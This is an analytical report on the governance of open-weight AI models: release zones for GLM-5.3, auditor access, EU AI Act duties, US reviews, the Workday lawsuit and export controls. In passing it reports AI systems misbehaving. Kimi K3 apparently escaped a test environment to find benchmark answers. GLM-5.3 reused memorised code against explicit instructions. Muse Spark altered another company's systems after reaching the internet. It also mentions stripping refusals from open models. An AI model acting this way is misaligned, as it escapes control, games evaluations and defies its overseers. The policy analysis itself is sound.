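Tracing can help sites recognise altered copies. Investigators can compare a model's weights with those of known models to work out which one it came from. Developers can also embed a hidden mark in the weights, or a statistical pattern in the text or images that the model produces. With some effort, people can remove or disguise all of these signs. Tracing identifies the model, not the person who misused it, so police would still need other evidence. It may be most useful before full release, when a developer could give each partner a slightly different copy and find out which copy had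 leaked.

Developers can't see misuse of downloaded models, but they can learn a little about it from misuse of their hosted services. If Z.ai notices a new kind of scam on its service, people are probably trying it with downloaded copies too. Tse and colleagues recommend that companies share such warnings and report incidents to one another, which would also help fill gaps in the record of misuse.

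The remaining defences lie outside AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which works regardless of which model, if any, advised the customer. Faster software updates likewise protect a hospital regardless of which model, if any, an attacker used. In 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made this kind of resilience one of the four main parts of the *Singapore Consensus*, arguing that a growing number of incidents had shown prevention to be insufficient. Z.ai has announced Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected open-source projects. However, such measures take years to spread.

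### The three zones applied to GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, uses these considerations to make a decision about release by placing each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that people have altered for harmful use | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
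| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections from the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer the model only through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for its field, such as biological or cyber risk | Suspend or postpone release |

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled user could do with it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework gives no formula for combining these four factors. Its guidance is to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because both careful users and criminals can get an open model.

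The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't assign it to a zone. The public evidence seems to rule out the green zone. The Firefox attacks show what the model can do, a well-funded group could probably get more out of it, and many organisations are slow to install security fixes. These conditions make it hard to call the risk broadly acceptable, particularly for copies with refusals removed.

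Whether GLM-5.3 belongs in yellow or red depends on limits in a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. If it is yellow, releasing the weights after a two-week delay is a problem, because the risk is supposed to be tolerable only while extra protections are in place, and most of Z.ai's protections stopped covering the model when it published the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many yellow-zone controls become obsolete at that point, yet they list staged release as a suitable treatment without saying what must change before the last stage. A stricter reading would let a developer publish a yellow model's weights only after new evidence or better defences had moved it into green.

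Z.AI's role as co-author calls for some caution. Three of its staff contributed to the framework, which presents Z.AI's release as a good example, and Wagner, who praised the delay in August, works for the other co-author. A developer that classifies its own model also has a commercial reason to choose green. However, the framework openly discusses points that don't favour Z.AI, including how easily people can strip safety training from open models, and recommends that developers test what a hostile expert could do with their weights.

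The framework leaves out the risk that a model will escape human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That may be premature. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. Closed models have done similar things, as Hugging Face discovered, but their developers can withdraw them.

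### What restricted release costs outside auditors

Any limit on who can have a model's weights also limits who can check the model. This is a small problem if the limit lasts two weeks and a much larger one if it is permanent.

Irregular's audit of GLM-5.3 illustrates what could be lost. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, so the score partly measured recall. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. Irregular found this by reviewing records of how the model worked as well as its final answers. An auditor of a closed model may need the developer's permission to see the equivalent records, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

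A developer that restricts access to a model also decides who can examine and criticise it. Anthropic's staff published some of the most detailed criticism of GLM-5.3's safeguards, but Z.ai would have had little reason to choose Anthropic as a launch partner. A permanent restriction on open models would also leave academics with fewer alternatives when closed developers refuse them access.

Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers and auditors access before, or instead of, full release. This would preserve much of the benefit of openness if auditors could examine the weights directly and publish their findings. It would also help if someone other than the developer, such as a government institute, chose at least some of the auditors. The developer could wait for their reports before publishing the weights, with a deadline so that a slow auditor could not block the release indefinitely.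 A month would have been long enough for CAISI's audit of GLM-5.2. If the release had then gone ahead, anyone who doubted the result could have downloaded the model and repeated the public tests.

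## Legal duties on open, on-device and specialised systems

Developers that delay a release so outsiders can test the model usually do so voluntarily. Legal duties depend on who supplies the model, who changes it and what it is used for. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a language model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. A retailer in the European Union downloads it, fine-tunes it on past job applications and runs it on its own servers to rank applicants.

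The EU's AI Act treats a base model and a hiring tool built on it separately. It puts most duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it under their own name. Anyone who develops a system and puts it to use under their own name is also a provider.

| Role | Main duties under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, if the open-source exemption applies | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
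| Laboratory, if the model poses "systemic risk" | Also document the model, test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | August 2025 |
| Retailer, as adapter of the model | None, unless its changes are very large | August 2025 |
| Retailer, as provider of the hiring tool | Manage risks, check the data, document the tool, keep logs and allow human oversight | December 2027 |
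| Retailer, as user of the hiring tool | Supervise it, keep its logs and tell applicants about it | December 2027 |

Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The laboratory and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. A common estimate of the number of operations is

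6 × parameters × training tokens

For the laboratory's model this gives 1.8 × 10²⁴, well above the threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also need a representative there. The open-source exemption removes these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The laboratory must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about either subject. But it no longer has to document its test results, which the retailer would need to judge whether the model suits hiring.

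Some well-known open-weight models may not qualify. The Commission rules out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Moonshot AI requires one from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Z.ai's security review for the largest companies hosting GLM-5.3 is easier to defend, since the Commission accepts proportionate safety conditions. However, whether a company faces the review depends on its revenue, which is a poor measure of how dangerous its use of the model is.

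A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. EU law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Designation matters for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. Their developers don't have to count the computing that trained the larger model, so a distilled model can be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

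Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. If the model is open, a recall order could stop the laboratory from distributing it but would not remove the copy on the retailer's servers.

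A newer EU rule deals directly with open releases. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the supply of AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The European Parliament and Council explain in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that providers must anticipate people getting round safeguards "without significant technical modification". What a provider must do after someone gets round its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system. The developer of an open image model therefore probably has to block simple prompting tricks, but its duty is less clear when someone fine-tunes the safeguards away.

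### When an adapter becomes responsible for the model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens. The number of parameters stays the same, so the ratio of computing is simply the ratio of tokens:

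100 million / 10 trillion = 1/100,000

The retailer would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold, so it will not become the model's provider this way. Even if it did, it would only have to document its own changes and the data it added.

The test works less well for deliberate removal of safeguards. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, then upload the altered copy for anyone to use. The Commission calls its one-third figure indicative, so it could still hold the uploader responsible if the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But an uploader who relied on the figure alone would conclude that they had no duties. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of changes above the threshold. This implies that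 developers of systemic-risk models should plan for smaller changes, including the removal of refusals.

The retailer could become the model's provider without changing the model. If the laboratory's licence clearly excludes the EU, and the retailer still builds the model into a system there, the Commission treats the retailer as the provider of both the model and the system. A company should therefore check the licence for territorial limits before it downloads a model.

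It can also be unclear what counts as changing the model. The retailer may add a system prompt, a filter and a scoring rule without changing the weights. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), gaps in current definitions make it unclear which companies have a provider's duties. The distinction between model and system matters because only changes to the model count towards the one-third test, while the retailer is responsible for the hiring tool however it was built.

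### The hiring tool and the delay to December 2027

The retailer would still have its duties if it published the finished tool under an open licence, because the Act's open-source exceptions do not cover "high-risk" systems (*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, 2025). High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices.

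The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 classifies hiring tools by what they do. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, while a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not. A tool that writes job descriptions may be exempt if a person has chosen the required qualifications, but not if the tool chooses them. The retailer's ranking tool is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

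The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The delay may last much longer for some systems. Mayer Brown explains that the rules will cover a system already in service on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. If the retailer launches its tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make a tool fairer. EU data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but they do not require the same documentation and logs.

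The Omnibus extended an existing permission, so more companies can now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The retailer can use such data to compare error rates between groups. The permission covers providers and users of AI systems, but does not entitle an outside auditor to the data.

### Duties that fall between the parties

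To document its tool properly, the retailer needs information that only the laboratory has. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). The Act exempts open-source components, but the European Commission's *Recital 89* makes clear that the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

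The law therefore requires the laboratory to reach an agreement with the retailer, although the open-source exemption frees it from writing documentation for such companies. In practice, the retailer just downloaded the model, and the laboratory doesn't know the retailer exists. A developer with thousands of such users is unlikely to negotiate with each one. The retailer can choose a fully open model with good documentation, or do the missing tests itself.

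A retailer that relies on developers' description pages will rarely find out how they complied with the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the pages of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 that mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two, and some developers used the claim to pass responsibility to users. One developer wrongly treated the Commission's 10²³ guideline as a fixed limit in the Act. Many small or specialised models have no duties as general-purpose models, so a page that doesn't mention the Act does not prove that the developer broke the law.

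*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when software suppliers pass responsibility to users who lack practical control. The retailer can reasonably be held responsible for the hiring data, the rejection threshold and the final decision, because it controls them, but it cannot discover a flaw in training data it has never seen.

### The question about Apple's on-device model

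AI Forensics found stereotypes in Apple's message summaries. The Decoder reports that the organisation also considers the model behind them general-purpose under EU law and thinks it might pose systemic risk because of its reach.

The first claim is plausible. By the usual estimate, training a model with 3 billion parameters passes 10²³ operations after about 5.6 trillion tokens. A model that runs on a phone is not exempt, because the Commission counts building a model into a mobile app as placing it on the market. Apple also cannot use the open-source exemption, because it keeps the weights closed.

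The model is very unlikely to meet the computing test for systemic risk. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take more than 550 trillion tokens, 55 times as many as the laboratory used in the example. For the model to be classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission would have to designate it on the basis of its impact, and the best argument for that is that it runs on hundreds of millions of devices.

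The classification determines whether Apple has to address the bias. If the model is classed as an ordinary general-purpose model, Apple would have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary. It would have to assess and reduce the model's wider risks only if the model were designated a systemic risk. Summarising messages is also not on the list of high-risk uses.

AI Forensics noted that Apple had not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and had a two-year transition period. That period covers models on the market before August 2025, so it will not cover the models Apple announced in June 2026 if they count as new.

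### American reviews of new models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern and act if necessary. The NTIA was assessing the models of 2024, long before GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox.

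A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Little about the framework is public, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open-weight models.

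MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues that a company's decision to publish a model's weights should not affect whether it has to test the model. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake, then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If open-weight models are excluded from the government's review, as they appear to be, version 1.2 would not be reviewed, even though Meta could not withdraw it after release.

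Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models. This understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can shut down the account or service used to do it. A stronger answer is that reviewers can test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the result would remain useful after release.

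MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. Tony Peng, a journalist he quotes, objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while criminals abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that a ban could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a banned model much harder to obtain and run. His reply is more convincing for large models than for small ones, because few criminals own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, but many own a laptop that can run a model with 8 billion parameters. For companies outside American jurisdiction, he relies on cooperation with China.

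MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models on the same terms as all others, and does not want to ban open models as such. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes tighter controls and calls for an end to export controls that fail, but argues that firms providing access to models, including those that host them, are often in the best position to act.

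Any American licensing scheme could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into such a scheme either way.

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law already applies to hiring software, though courts are still deciding who is liable. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

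The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported this theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court wanted, in part, to avoid a loophole that would leave nobody liable.

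In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. HR Dive reports that Workday later argued that federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin again refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). Workday had argued that California law did not protect applicants in other states who sought jobs outside California. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held the law could apply to conduct at Workday's Californian headquarters. These rulings do not decide whether the software discriminated.

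If the retailer were American, it would have no vendor to share liability for a tool it built itself. The agent theory would be hard to extend to the laboratory, because the retailer never delegated hiring decisions to it. A firm that fine-tuned the model and sold screening as a service would be in much the same position as Workday.

### What export controls can reach

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can restrict a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the government lifted the controls nearly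 three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

No such order could switch off a model that people have downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting closed models' weights did not cover published weights. American export controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China. Khawam concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips and cloud services that large models need, but controls on them would do little about models that run on a laptop.

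A government has the most power over model weights before their developer publishes them, and China may soon use that power. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

The draft export controls that China published on 16 October suggest a compromise. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. ChinaTalk's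 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

If the retailer had built its tool on a Chinese model, these rules would let it keep using its copy. It might wait longer for the next version, or never get it if the Chinese authorities refused a licence.

### What outside auditors can demand

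The AI Act gives public authorities powers of access. The Commission can require a provider to give access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and may appoint independent experts to carry this out. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider. A university researcher or a charity such as AI Forensics has no right under the Act to demand access to a model, and neither does a rejected applicant who wants to test the retailer's tool.

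For an open model, the licence largely makes up for this. To qualify for the EU exemption, the laboratory must let anyone use and modify the model, so it can hardly sue an auditor for testing the model. Auditors of closed models depend on the developer's terms of service and risk losing their accounts or facing a claim for breach of contract. The retailer's tool is the hardest for auditors to access because, although its base model is public, the fine-tuned weights, job applications and hiring decisions are on the retailer's own servers.

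Legal protection for auditors is also narrow. The Act contains no general protection from lawsuits for people who test AI systems in good faith. The lawmakers behind the Digital Omnibus say that the ban on systems producing child abuse images should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance, where national law provides a defence. An auditor therefore has to check each country's law before starting.

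In the United States, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not voluntarily show an auditor. Mobley's lawyers can seek Workday's records through the court, though judges often keep such material confidential. This process is slow, and it is available only once someone has a plausible claim that the software harmed them.
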